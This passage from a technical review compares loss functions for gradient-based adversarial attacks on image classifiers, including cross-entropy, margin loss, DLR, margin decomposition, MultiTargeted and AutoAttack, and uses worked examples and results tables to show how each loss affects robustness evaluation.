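Cross-entropy has another problem that perfect arithmetic would not remove, which Robey (2024) explains in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so a defender who lowers it also limits the number of errors. But an attacker can raise it without causing any errors, because the zero-one loss can stay at zero while its upper bound increases.

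The ten-class example given earlier is one case of Robey's counterexample, in which a correct prediction has a higher cross-entropy than an incorrect one. The gap widens as the number of classes K grows. The correct prediction gives the correct class a probability just above 1/K, so its cross-entropy rises with K. The incorrect prediction gives the correct class a probability just under one half, so its cross-entropy stays near log 2. With 1,000 classes and probabilities of 0.0011 and 0.4999, the cross-entropies are 6.81 and 0.69, so the correct prediction's loss is almost ten times as high. The thesis calls the two outputs logit vectors, but its cross-entropy values are right only if the entries are probabilities.

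Le and colleagues work out that a correct prediction can have any cross-entropy from 0 up to log K, and an error can have any value from log 2 upwards.

| Classes | Cross-entropy of a correct prediction | Cross-entropy of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.69 | 0.69 or more |
| 10 | below 2.30 | above 0.69 |
| 100 | below 4.61 | above 0.69 |
| 1,000 | below 6.91 | above 0.69 |

With two classes, the cross-entropy ranges of correctly classified and misclassified images do not overlap, because cross-entropy then depends only on the logit gap and ranks images in the same order as the margin loss. With three or more classes the ranges overlap, and the overlap widens as the number of classes grows. The logit gap's ranges do not overlap for any number of classes.

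Robey's example compares two outputs but doesn't show that an attack would move from one to the other. A small linear model shows that an attack can do this. The model has ten classes, and the attacker can move the image along a line from t = −1 to t = 1, starting at t = 0. The correct class's logit stays at 0, class 2's logit is −1 + 2t, and the other eight classes each have a logit of −2 − 1.5t.

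| Position t | Logit gap m | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.78 | correct |
| 0 (start) | 1 | 0.90 | correct |
| 1 | −1 | 1.38 | wrong |

At the start, class 2 has a probability of 0.15 and the other eight wrong classes have 0.44 between them. Those eight together have a larger effect on the cross-entropy gradient, so the attack moves left and ends at t = −1, where the model is still correct. Extra steps won't help because this point is the true maximum of the cross-entropy loss. The margin-loss attack targets class 2, the most likely wrong class, and reaches the error at t = 1.

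A random start could make the cross-entropy attack succeed. Above about t = 0.23, cross-entropy increases with t, so a run that starts there reaches the error. But if the attacker then keeps the run with the highest loss, they will keep the one that ended at t = −1 and discard the adversarial example. The attacker should therefore check the predicted label when choosing which result to keep.

Multiplying the logits by any number above log 6, or about 1.8, also changes the outcome, because the closest rival then dominates the gradient and the attack moves right from the start. For any multiplier c, cross-entropy divided by c differs from max(−m, 0) by at most log K / c. A large multiplier therefore makes cross-entropy rank images almost as the margin loss does, but it also makes the gradient vanish sooner. An attacker who keeps cross-entropy needs a multiplier large enough for the closest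 rival to dominate the gradient, but small enough that the gradient doesn't vanish too soon.

Le and colleagues use the term surrogate loss misalignment for a related problem, the misranking of models described earlier. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks, one of which had higher accuracy under attack but also higher cross-entropy, under every version of the distortion budget they plotted. They also prove that a model an attack can fool on nearly every image may have a lower worst-case loss than a model it can never fool. A margin loss does not repair this, because the proof covers margin and logit-ratio losses too.

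### Keeping cross-entropy and rescaling the logits

Yu and Xu's loss, called MIFPE, keeps cross-entropy and chooses a new scale at every step:

CE(T · Z / Δ), with T = 1

Here Δ is the current difference between the two highest logits. Dividing the logits by Δ, as Weng and colleagues did in their margin-based calibration for transfer attacks, fixes the top class's lead at 1. Until the attack succeeds, the wrong classes of a ten-class model therefore together have between 27% and 77% of the probability, whether the original gap was 0.1 or 110, so the gradient can't vanish.

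Yu and colleagues objected that T = 1 was an empirical choice and derived a replacement, which they call T-MIFPE. Write t for the factor, c = t/Δ for the resulting scale and p₁ for the top class's probability at that scale. The part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes has the weight

c(1 − p₁)

The relative rounding error is at most a fixed precision limit divided by the size of this part, so the best t is the one that makes the weight largest. If t is too small, c makes the whole gradient small. If it is too large, 1 − p₁ shrinks exponentially. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the peak is at

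t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B is the sum of exp(c(Z_j − Z_top)) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by Z_j − Z_top. The paper treats this condition as linear in t, but B and S both contain t, so the attacker has to solve the equation numerically.

With a single rival, the equation reduces to t = 1 + e^−t, which gives t* ≈ 1.28. With nine equally close rivals, it becomes t = 1 + 9e^−t, which gives t* ≈ 2.10. At T = 1, the weight is 97% of its maximum in the first case and 70% in the second. The precision limit for 32-bit numbers is about 10⁻⁷, so either choice keeps the rounding error very small, and the derived factor corrects little.

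Once the model misclassifies the image, T-MIFPE uses a different formula, which usually enlarges the logits until the correct class's probability is about to underflow. At that scale, the gradient of cross-entropy points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the logit gap, so T-MIFPE behaves much like a margin loss. This change can't affect robust accuracy if the attack has already stored the misclassified image.

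Yu and colleagues compared the losses in a 100-step PGD attack with momentum. The table gives robust accuracy for some of their models, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last column is for AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that used at least 4,900 steps.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon network, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
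| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 45.75% | 45.81% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16% | 32.24% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

On the Atzmon network, the margin loss and both rescaled losses give results within 0.1 points of each other, all about 39 points below cross-entropy. Cross-entropy failed there because of numerical underflow, so any loss that avoids the underflow fixes the problem.

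The other rows need a different explanation. The margin loss is at most 1.3 points better than cross-entropy on these models and sometimes slightly worse, while MIFPE beats the margin loss by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Floating-point errors can't account for MIFPE's lead over the margin loss, because the margin loss has no exponentials to underflow. Yu and colleagues suggest that the margin loss is weaker because it ignores most of the logits, which fits the results better than floating-point error does. The derived factor adds almost nothing to MIFPE in most rows, and all the runs used one random seed, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

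Even with rescaling, cross-entropy can be highest at a point that the network classifies correctly. In the linear example, the top two logits differ by exactly 1 at the start, so MIFPE leaves them unchanged and moves left, as plain cross-entropy does. T-MIFPE's factor there is about 1.2, below the 1.8 needed to reverse the direction. MIFPE's good results on trained networks suggest that such cases are uncommon, or that they harm an attack less than following one rival class at a time does.

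### A defence that only one loss exposes

A 2026 defence shows how misleading a test with a single loss still is. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ordinary networks with a method called ConjMask. Before the training step, ConjMask takes training images that the network gets wrong or is very unsure of and blends random noise into the pixels where the product of pixel value and cross-entropy gradient is largest. It doesn't train on adversarial examples or alter images when the network is in use.

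Zhang and colleagues attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 8/255, using Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD with two losses. They also tested a variant with a penalty on the spread of the logits and an extra consistency term.

| Network and training | No attack | Cross-entropy attack | Logit-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 91.52% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
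| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask with logit penalty | 87.64% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask with logit penalty | 81.18% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask with logit penalty | 71.24% | 14.59% | 15.91% |

The ConjMask ResNet-18 would look far more robust than the TRADES network if tested only with a cross-entropy attack, and it is also more accurate on clean images. But the logit-ratio attack fooled the ConjMask ResNet-18 on almost every image. The attack was less effective against ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, which kept 13.96% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report both attacks and describe ConjMask as a test of their theory rather than a comprehensive defence.

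They attribute the pattern to a weaker link between the pixels and the cross-entropy gradient, and they state that the networks use no gradient obfuscation when deployed. But large logits could produce the same pattern. The variant that penalises the spread of the logits was much easier to attack with cross-entropy, and accuracy on ResNet-18 fell from 77.02% to 36.92%. This result is only suggestive, because the variant also changed other parts of the training. Dividing the ConjMask network's logits by a constant and repeating the cross-entropy attack, as Croce and Hein did, would test the large-logit explanation directly.

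With the penalty, cross-entropy became the stronger attack on all three networks. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so the true robust accuracy of the penalised ResNet-18 is at most 36.92%. Attacking with the logit-ratio loss alone would have given an estimate of 43.29%.

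## When does a margin loss itself point the wrong way?

An attack that reached the lowest logit gap within the distortion limit would always find an adversarial example if one existed, but PGD takes local steps and can miss that minimum. This can happen when the attack lowers the gap by shrinking all the logits together, when the correct class's logit dominates the gradient, or when the attack moves toward a wrong class whose logit can't exceed the correct class's within the limit.

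Researchers have proposed a repair for each problem: dividing the gap by another difference between logits, attacking the two logits separately at first, and running the attack once for each wrong class. Running the attack once per wrong class has the strongest evidence, and it also fixes much of what the other two repairs address.

### The scale of the logits

Croce and Hein designed the logit-ratio loss of the previous section so that rescaling a model's logits would not change it. Its full name is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

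DLR = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

Here Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits, and the attacker maximises the loss. For logits (6, 4, 1) with class 1 correct, DLR is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. For (600, 400, 100), it is −200/500, also −0.4. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the model is correct and is positive when it is wrong.

DLR needs at least three classes. With two, the only logit difference available for the denominator is the gap already in the numerator, so the ratio would always be −1 or 1, with zero gradient. Le and colleagues set the loss to 0 when the top three logits tie, because the denominator is then zero.

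The targeted form replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class t:

−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z_(1) − (Z_(3) + Z_(4))/2)

If the denominator were still Z_(1) − Z_(3), the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target ranked third. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this, but the model then needs at least four classes. The numerator compares the target only with the correct class. Once the target ranks above the correct class, the model is wrong, even if another class ranks above both.

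A constant factor often makes no difference to an attack, though. L∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and Croce and Hein's L2 attack divides the gradient by its length, so the factor has no effect on either unless the logits are extreme enough to cause floating-point errors. Scale matters more for the choice of c and κ, and for attacks whose steps are proportional to the raw gradient.

A factor that varies from one point to the next is more troublesome, because taking the sign of the gradient doesn't remove it. Suppose a perturbation halves all the logits, from (6, 4, 1) to (3, 2, 0.5). The gap between the top two falls from 2 to 1, although the ratios between the logits stay the same. A margin attack could use up its distortion limit lowering the model's overall confidence, without raising any other class's logit to the level of the correct one. DLR stays at −0.4, so an attack that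 maximises it gains nothing from such a change.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, removed the scale differently. Apart from a constant, each logit is the product of three numbers: the length of the image's final-layer feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Their attack applies cross-entropy to the cosines alone. On a TRADES network, its strength stayed the same when they multiplied the logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. However, the class with the largest cosine isn't always the class with the largest logit, so the attack can target a slightly different boundary from the model's.

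### What the denominator does to the direction

Since sign steps discard constant factors, any difference between DLR and the plain gap in such an attack must come mostly from the direction of the gradient. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, write this gradient out, and it contains a term for the third-ranked class. While the model is correct, it simplifies to a positive multiple of

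∇Z_(2) − (1 − r)∇Z_y − r∇Z_(3), where r = (Z_y − Z_(2)) / (Z_y − Z_(3))

The ratio r is DLR without its minus sign. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the top three logits.

| Loss and logits | Correct class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, any logits | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DLR, (6, 5.9, 1) | −0.98 | +1 | −0.02 |
| DLR, (6, 4, 1) | −0.6 | +1 | −0.4 |
| DLR, (6, 1.1, 1) | −0.02 | +1 | −0.98 |

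Near the decision boundary, the gradients of DLR and the margin loss point in almost the same direction. When the two highest incorrect logits are nearly equal and far below the correct class's logit, DLR mostly pushes those two apart and hardly lowers the correct class's logit. This seems to waste steps, but it may help on models where the correct class's logit is misleading.

The evidence on whether the extra term helps is mixed. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks with Croce and Hein's version of PGD. On 18 of them, the margin loss and DLR gave accuracies within 1.1 percentage points of each other. The exception was a network by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard with logits close to zero, where accuracy was 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with DLR.

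Schwinn and colleagues link the weak attacks on this network to its tiny logits. But the attack uses gradient signs, so scaling all the logits by a constant factor can't explain why the margin loss did so much worse than DLR, unless rounding played a part. A scale that varies between points could explain it, as could the direction that DLR's denominator adds to the gradient.

On a more typical network, the denominator slightly weakened the attack. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared seven ways of scaling the difference Z_y − Z_t in a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. The unscaled difference did best, fooling the network on 5,219 of the 10,000 test images. Targeted DLR came sixth with 5,078. The unscaled difference succeeded on 143 images where targeted DLR failed, and the reverse happened on only two.

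### When one logit dominates the gradient

If raising the strongest rival's logit and lowering the correct class's require opposite changes to a pixel, the logit with the larger gradient decides which way the pixel moves. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, argue that this can send an attack in the wrong direction, and they illustrate it with curves for a one-dimensional input. The formulas below have the same features. Class 1 is correct, the input starts at x = 0, and the attacker may move it by up to ε = 2:

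- Z_1 = 3 − x
- Z_2 = 1 − 0.5x, plus x² when x is negative

| x | Z_1 | Z_2 | Gap m | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 6 | −1 | wrong |
| −1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | correct |
| 0 (start) | 3 | 1 | 2 | correct |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | correct |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | correct |

At the start, moving right lowers Z_1 twice as fast as Z_2, so the gap between them shrinks. The margin attack keeps moving right and ends at x = 2, where the model is still correct. The adversarial example is at x = −2. An attack that maximized Z_2 alone would move left from the start and reach it, even though Z_1 rises along the way.

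The gap is still lowest at x = −2, so the loss ranks the points correctly and only the local search fails. A random start would help here, because the margin attack moves left from any point below −0.25, and those points make up about 44% of the allowed range.

Ma and colleagues measure the problem on real networks using what they call the gradient imbalance ratio. They take the pixels where the two logit terms pull in opposite directions and split them into two groups according to which term is stronger. They then sum the absolute gradient of the gap over each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller.

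Suppose three pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 2 for the rival's logit, and −1, 4 and 1 for minus the correct class's logit. The rival's term is larger in magnitude at the first pixel, where the net gradient is 2, and the correct class's term is larger at the second, where the net gradient is 3. The two terms have the same sign at the third pixel, so that pixel doesn't count. The ratio is 3/2, or 1.5.

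The ratio can signal that an attack overestimates robustness, but it doesn't measure by how much. It describes the gradient at one point, and the balance can change within a few steps. MART, a form of adversarial training, has a higher ratio than two of the defences that Ma and colleagues class as affected, yet under their attack it was 11 and 34 points more robust than those two.

### Margin decomposition

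Ma and colleagues' repair, the margin decomposition attack, follows one logit at a time before it turns to the gap:

1. Start at a random point within the distortion limit.
2. For the first 20 of 100 steps, follow a single logit. Successive restarts alternate between raising the strongest rival's logit and lowering the correct class's.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, lower the full gap.
4. Repeat from new random points and keep the best result.

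The step size begins at 2ε in each stage and shrinks to zero, so the early steps can cross the whole allowed region.

They tested margin decomposition on 17 defences for CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 8/255. They counted six as affected because the attack lowered their accuracy to more than 2 points below the best result from four other attacks. The table gives the robust accuracy of these six, with TRADES as an unaffected example. The attack with a diversified start uses the margin loss, but its first two steps follow a randomly weighted sum of the logits.

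| Defence | Margin loss | Cross-entropy | Diversified start | DLR | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 73.05% | 50.85% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 69.35% | 44.89% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.68% | 60.61% | 46.32% | 50.54% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.50% | 61.20% | 44.73% | 46.36% | 39.39% |
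| MMA training | 48.10% | 47.96% | 46.43% | 46.39% | 43.82% |
| JARN-AT1 | 50.15% | 19.36% | 19.73% | 20.57% | 17.32% |
| TRADES | 55.07% | 54.98% | 54.83% | 53.66% | 52.74% |

On the first four defences, attacks using the plain margin loss overestimated accuracy by 20 to 28 points, and cross-entropy was no better. DLR did much better, perhaps because it puts less weight on the correct class's logit when the other classes' logits are nearly equal. The DLR attack also took larger early steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

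The same question applies to margin decomposition, since Ma and colleagues found that large first steps made it clearly stronger. But they also compared losses in a 20-step attack with a fixed step size. There, raising the rival's logit alone succeeded more often than lowering the full gap on these four defences, but less often on a network with standard adversarial training. So the choice of logit matters even when the step size is fixed.

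On 1,000 images, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points at most compared with a single 40-step run, and it did not lower accuracy at all on bilateral training. The success of random starts in the one-dimensional example evidently doesn't carry over to thousands of pixels. Adding momentum made the attack weaker on three of the four defences.

The usual checks for gradient masking also failed to reveal that the figures were inflated. On all four defences, many small steps worked better than one large step, an attack with no effective distortion limit always succeeded, and testing 100,000 random samples per image turned up no adversarial example that PGD had missed.

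### The link to label smoothing

Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use label smoothing, which moves part of each training label's probability from the correct class to the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that this evens out the wrong classes' logits and makes them less sensitive to the pixels, so the correct class's logit dominates the gradient. To test this, they trained the same architecture with and without smoothing.

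| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Under PGD, smoothing appeared to add 5.8 points of robustness to the adversarially trained network, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly. Smoothing also raised the imbalance ratio. This is good evidence that smoothing can make PGD overestimate robustness, although it comes from one architecture and a strong smoothing setting of 0.5. Imbalance may not be the only mechanism, because smoothing also brings the logits of the incorrect classes close together, which makes it harder for the attack to target the right one.

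Smoothing can't explain the other three affected defences. MMA and sensible training both stop perturbing a training image at a set point, which Ma and colleagues think evens things out much as smoothing does. JARN-AT1 trains the network's gradients to resemble natural images, and they suspect this suppresses the gradients of the wrong classes.

The effect is smaller on later networks. Xie and colleagues attacked the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Margin decomposition lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 points more than PGD with the plain margin loss. On 11 ImageNet models, the difference was 1.1 to 2.0 points.

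### Following only the strongest rival

The strongest rival class can change during an attack. Suppose class 2 leads class 3 by 0.1, and a step raises class 2's score but raises class 3's by 0.3 more. Class 3 is now the strongest rival, so the next step follows a different gradient.

Such a switch isn't necessarily harmful. If the logits are linear in the pixels and the attack takes plain gradient steps away from the limit, it can switch only to a rival whose gap has a steeper gradient, and it never switches back. If the logits are nonlinear, the attack may switch back and forth between rivals and waste steps.

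Staying with the wrong rival is a more basic problem. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give a one-dimensional example with three classes and linear logits. In a version with numbers, the attacker can move the input from t = −1 to t = 1, and the correct class leads the others by

- class 1: 1 − 0.5t
- class 2: 1 + 1.5t

Class 1 never scores higher than the correct class, which still leads it by 0.5 at t = 1. Class 2 does at t = −1, where its gap is −0.5. But class 1 scores higher than class 2 at every positive t, so a margin attack that starts there moves toward t = 1 and fails. Each random start has a 50% chance of success, and two starts raise the chance to 75%. Gowal and colleagues also show a harder case, in which two starts succeed only 25% of the time.

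This problem gets worse as models become more robust. Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a one-dimensional input. PGD with two random starts always found an error when both wrong classes were within reach, but it succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. A robust model has few wrong classes within reach, so the highest-scoring wrong class at the start is less likely to be one of them.

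Real attacks do concentrate on a few classes. Schwinn and colleagues found that untargeted attacks mostly made models confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. Similar classes may be the easiest to confuse, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the attacks missed anything. But the attack succeeded more often when they added random noise to the model's probabilities at each step so that it explored more rivals. Their loss, Jitter, combines this noise with rescaled logits, and it reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR did on all 19 networks.

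Xie and colleagues involve the other classes without using noise, by replacing the logit gap with the difference between two probabilities, p_y − max_{i≠y} p_i. While the model is confident, lowering this difference raises every wrong class's logit relative to the correct one. As the difference shrinks, the effect concentrates on the most probable wrong class.

Carlini and Wagner tested a hinge on this same difference in class probabilities, and tiny gradients hampered it. PGD largely avoids that problem because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Adversarially trained models are also usually less confident, which makes such tiny gradients less likely.

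### One run for each wrong class

MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues propose, runs PGD on the difference Z_y − Z_t for every wrong class t and keeps the best result, so it doesn't rely on the current ranking. In the example above, the run against class 2 moves left from any starting point and always succeeds. Carlini and Wagner's best-case attack had already tried every wrong class, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that targeting each class can beat a single untargeted attack.

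Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best possible perturbation if the logits are linear functions of the pixels throughout the allowed region and that region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual L2 and L∞ limits define convex regions. Under these conditions, the attack needs C − 1 runs for C classes.

Each difference Z_y − Z_t is linear, and a linear function on a convex region has no false minimum where PGD could get stuck. The overall gap is the smallest of these differences, so one of the runs must reach its lowest value. PGD run directly on the gap can get stuck, because the smallest of several linear functions can have a separate local minimum for each rival.

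Real networks are only roughly linear near an image, so the theorem is a guide to where the method should work. Adversarial training tends to make networks more linear on CIFAR-10, and MultiTargeted did better than PGD on that dataset with the same number of gradient steps. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD, and the accuracy of a TRADES network to 53.07%, compared with 53.70%. PGD did better on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which is far from linear, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues conclude that many restarts on one loss are more useful on such a network than many different targets.

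The gain can be much larger. On one network in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), accuracy was 61.10% after untargeted PGD and 56.30% after MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted used about nine times as many steps, but the extra steps alone probably don't explain the difference, because 1,000 restarts of the untargeted attack did slightly worse than 20 longer restarts.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR, with five restarts, against targeted DLR on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but usually weaker on MNIST. Its largest gain was 12.5 points, against sensible adversarial training. The six largest gains were all on networks from five of the six defences that Ma and colleagues classify as having imbalanced gradients.

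This overlap makes it hard to say which fault sent the untargeted attacks in the wrong direction. Ma and colleagues ran tests with a separate run for each wrong class and measured the following robust accuracies.

| Defence | Z_y − Z_t | Targeted DLR | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
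| Sensible adversarial training | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| MMA training | 42.74% | 41.72% | 41.45% |
| JARN-AT1 | 17.10% | 16.58% | 16.63% |
| TRADES | 52.61% | 52.53% | 52.51% |

With a run for every class, margin decomposition beats targeted DLR by at most 1.5 points, whereas it beat untargeted DLR by as much as 10.6. Choosing the target therefore removes most of margin decomposition's advantage. But the first column shows that separate runs aren't always enough. On adversarial interpolation, the plain difference left accuracy almost 29 points higher than the other two attacks did.

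Step size is a likely reason. Ma and colleagues ran the plain difference with steps of 0.8/255, while the other two attacks began with steps of 16/255. Gowal and colleagues' original version also began with steps of 0.1 on the pixel scale, or about 25/255. DLR's denominator can't be essential, because margin decomposition matches DLR on this defence without one.

### The cost, and how to reduce it

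At 100 steps per run, trying every wrong class takes 900 gradient steps per image with ten classes, 9,900 with a hundred and 99,900 with a thousand. Each run takes as much compute as ordinary PGD, but the number of runs makes the full method impractical on ImageNet.

Most of the benefit comes from a few targets. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes beat PGD with equal computation on three of four CIFAR-10 networks and on all three ImageNet networks. With three targets, Gao and colleagues' attack kept 99.13% of the full attack's successes on CIFAR-10 in about a third of the time, and 99.49% on CIFAR-100 in about 3% of the time. Their attack also stops as soon as one target succeeds, so only images that resist the first two targets need a third run.

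In Gao and colleagues' tests on four datasets, trying the targets one by one raised the share of images that fooled ordinary adversarially trained networks by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run with the margin loss.

Adding noise takes fewer runs than attacking each target class separately, but doesn't fully replace it. On the MMA network, Jitter lowered accuracy to 43.62% after 1,000 steps, while Croce and Hein's targeted DLR lowered it to 41.74% after 900. Croce and Hein included targeted DLR on nine classes in their AutoAttack. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) still cites AutoAttack for reliable evaluation, and Gao and colleagues' attack as an alternative that takes less computation.

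## Which loss breaks the most images under a fixed distortion limit?

No loss breaks the most images on every model. The margin loss and DLR usually beat cross-entropy, but most of their average lead comes from a few unusual models. On recent robust models, a loss based on the difference between two class probabilities has done better than all three. Starting a run with cross-entropy and ending it with a margin loss does slightly better still. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines several attacks so that the result doesn't depend on a single loss.

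The hinge's threshold matters much less here than in a minimum-distortion attack, because the attack doesn't penalize changes within the limit ε. An image counts as broken once any step gives it a wrong label, so it makes no difference whether the loss then goes flat or still has a gradient. Before that point, the hinge with κ = 0 has the same gradient as the plain logit gap. Most comparisons therefore use the margin loss without a threshold.

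Randomised models are an exception, because they can give the same image different labels on different runs. An image just past the boundary may be classified correctly on another run, so pushing it further helps. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on such models, and cross-entropy beat DLR in every one, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

### Three losses on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on 43 models built to resist L∞ attacks. They used both ordinary PGD and their improved version, Auto-PGD or APGD, which sets its own step size:

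1. Start with steps of 2ε, and add a quarter of the previous move to each new one.
2. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stalled since the last checkpoint without a change of step size.
3. After each halving, return to the point with the best loss so far.

The loss therefore affects the direction of each step and determines when the steps shrink and which point the search returns to.

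The table gives average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The PGD row shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

With APGD, the margin loss leads cross-entropy by 4.5 points on average, but four models account for about four-fifths of that lead. One is the Atzmon network, where cross-entropy underflows. Another is a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, which keeps 85.58% accuracy when attacked with cross-entropy and almost none with the margin loss. On the other 39 models, the average lead is about 0.9 points. Cross-entropy is the stronger loss on roughly a third of all 43 models.

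DLR's lead over the margin loss also comes from only five networks, which were trained with the four methods on which Ma and colleagues found the plain margin loss most misleading. On the other 38 models, the margin loss was about 0.6 points stronger on average. When Croce and Hein compared the losses by their best result from any version of PGD or APGD, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. They preferred DLR because its failures were less severe. For L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

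### How AutoAttack combines losses

Since each loss fails badly on some model, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- APGD with untargeted cross-entropy, run once
- APGD with targeted DLR, run against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- a targeted version of FAB, a minimum-distortion attack, run against the same number of classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries

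AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Different attacks may break different images, so a network's accuracy under AutoAttack can be lower than its accuracy under the strongest single attack. The table covers four CIFAR-10 networks under an L∞ limit of about 8/255.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
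|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Pang network, no adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| JARN | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first network, targeted DLR alone broke almost as many images as the whole combination. The other three networks show why the combination is useful. The k-winners-take-all network is discontinuous, so its gradients are a poor guide, and the random search broke more images than any gradient attack.

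Targeted DLR was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four components. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of them, whereas cross-entropy was once 89 points behind. However, targeted DLR had nine runs and cross-entropy had one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 non-random models tested, by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

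### Switching losses within one run

AutoAttack starts each attack from scratch. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead changed the loss partway through a single run. They split 100 PGD steps into two or three equal stages, and each stage began where the previous one had ended. All runs started from the original image and used a fixed step size of ε/4.

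On all 25 models tested, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss during the attack broke more images than any loss used alone. The table shows four of the models.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Cross-entropy, then margin | Cross-entropy, margin, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 52.24% | 52.59% | 50.29% | 50.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.45% | 51.41% |
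| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 33.17% | 30.84% | 29.43% | 29.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 38.78% | 37.62% | 35.30% | 35.26% |

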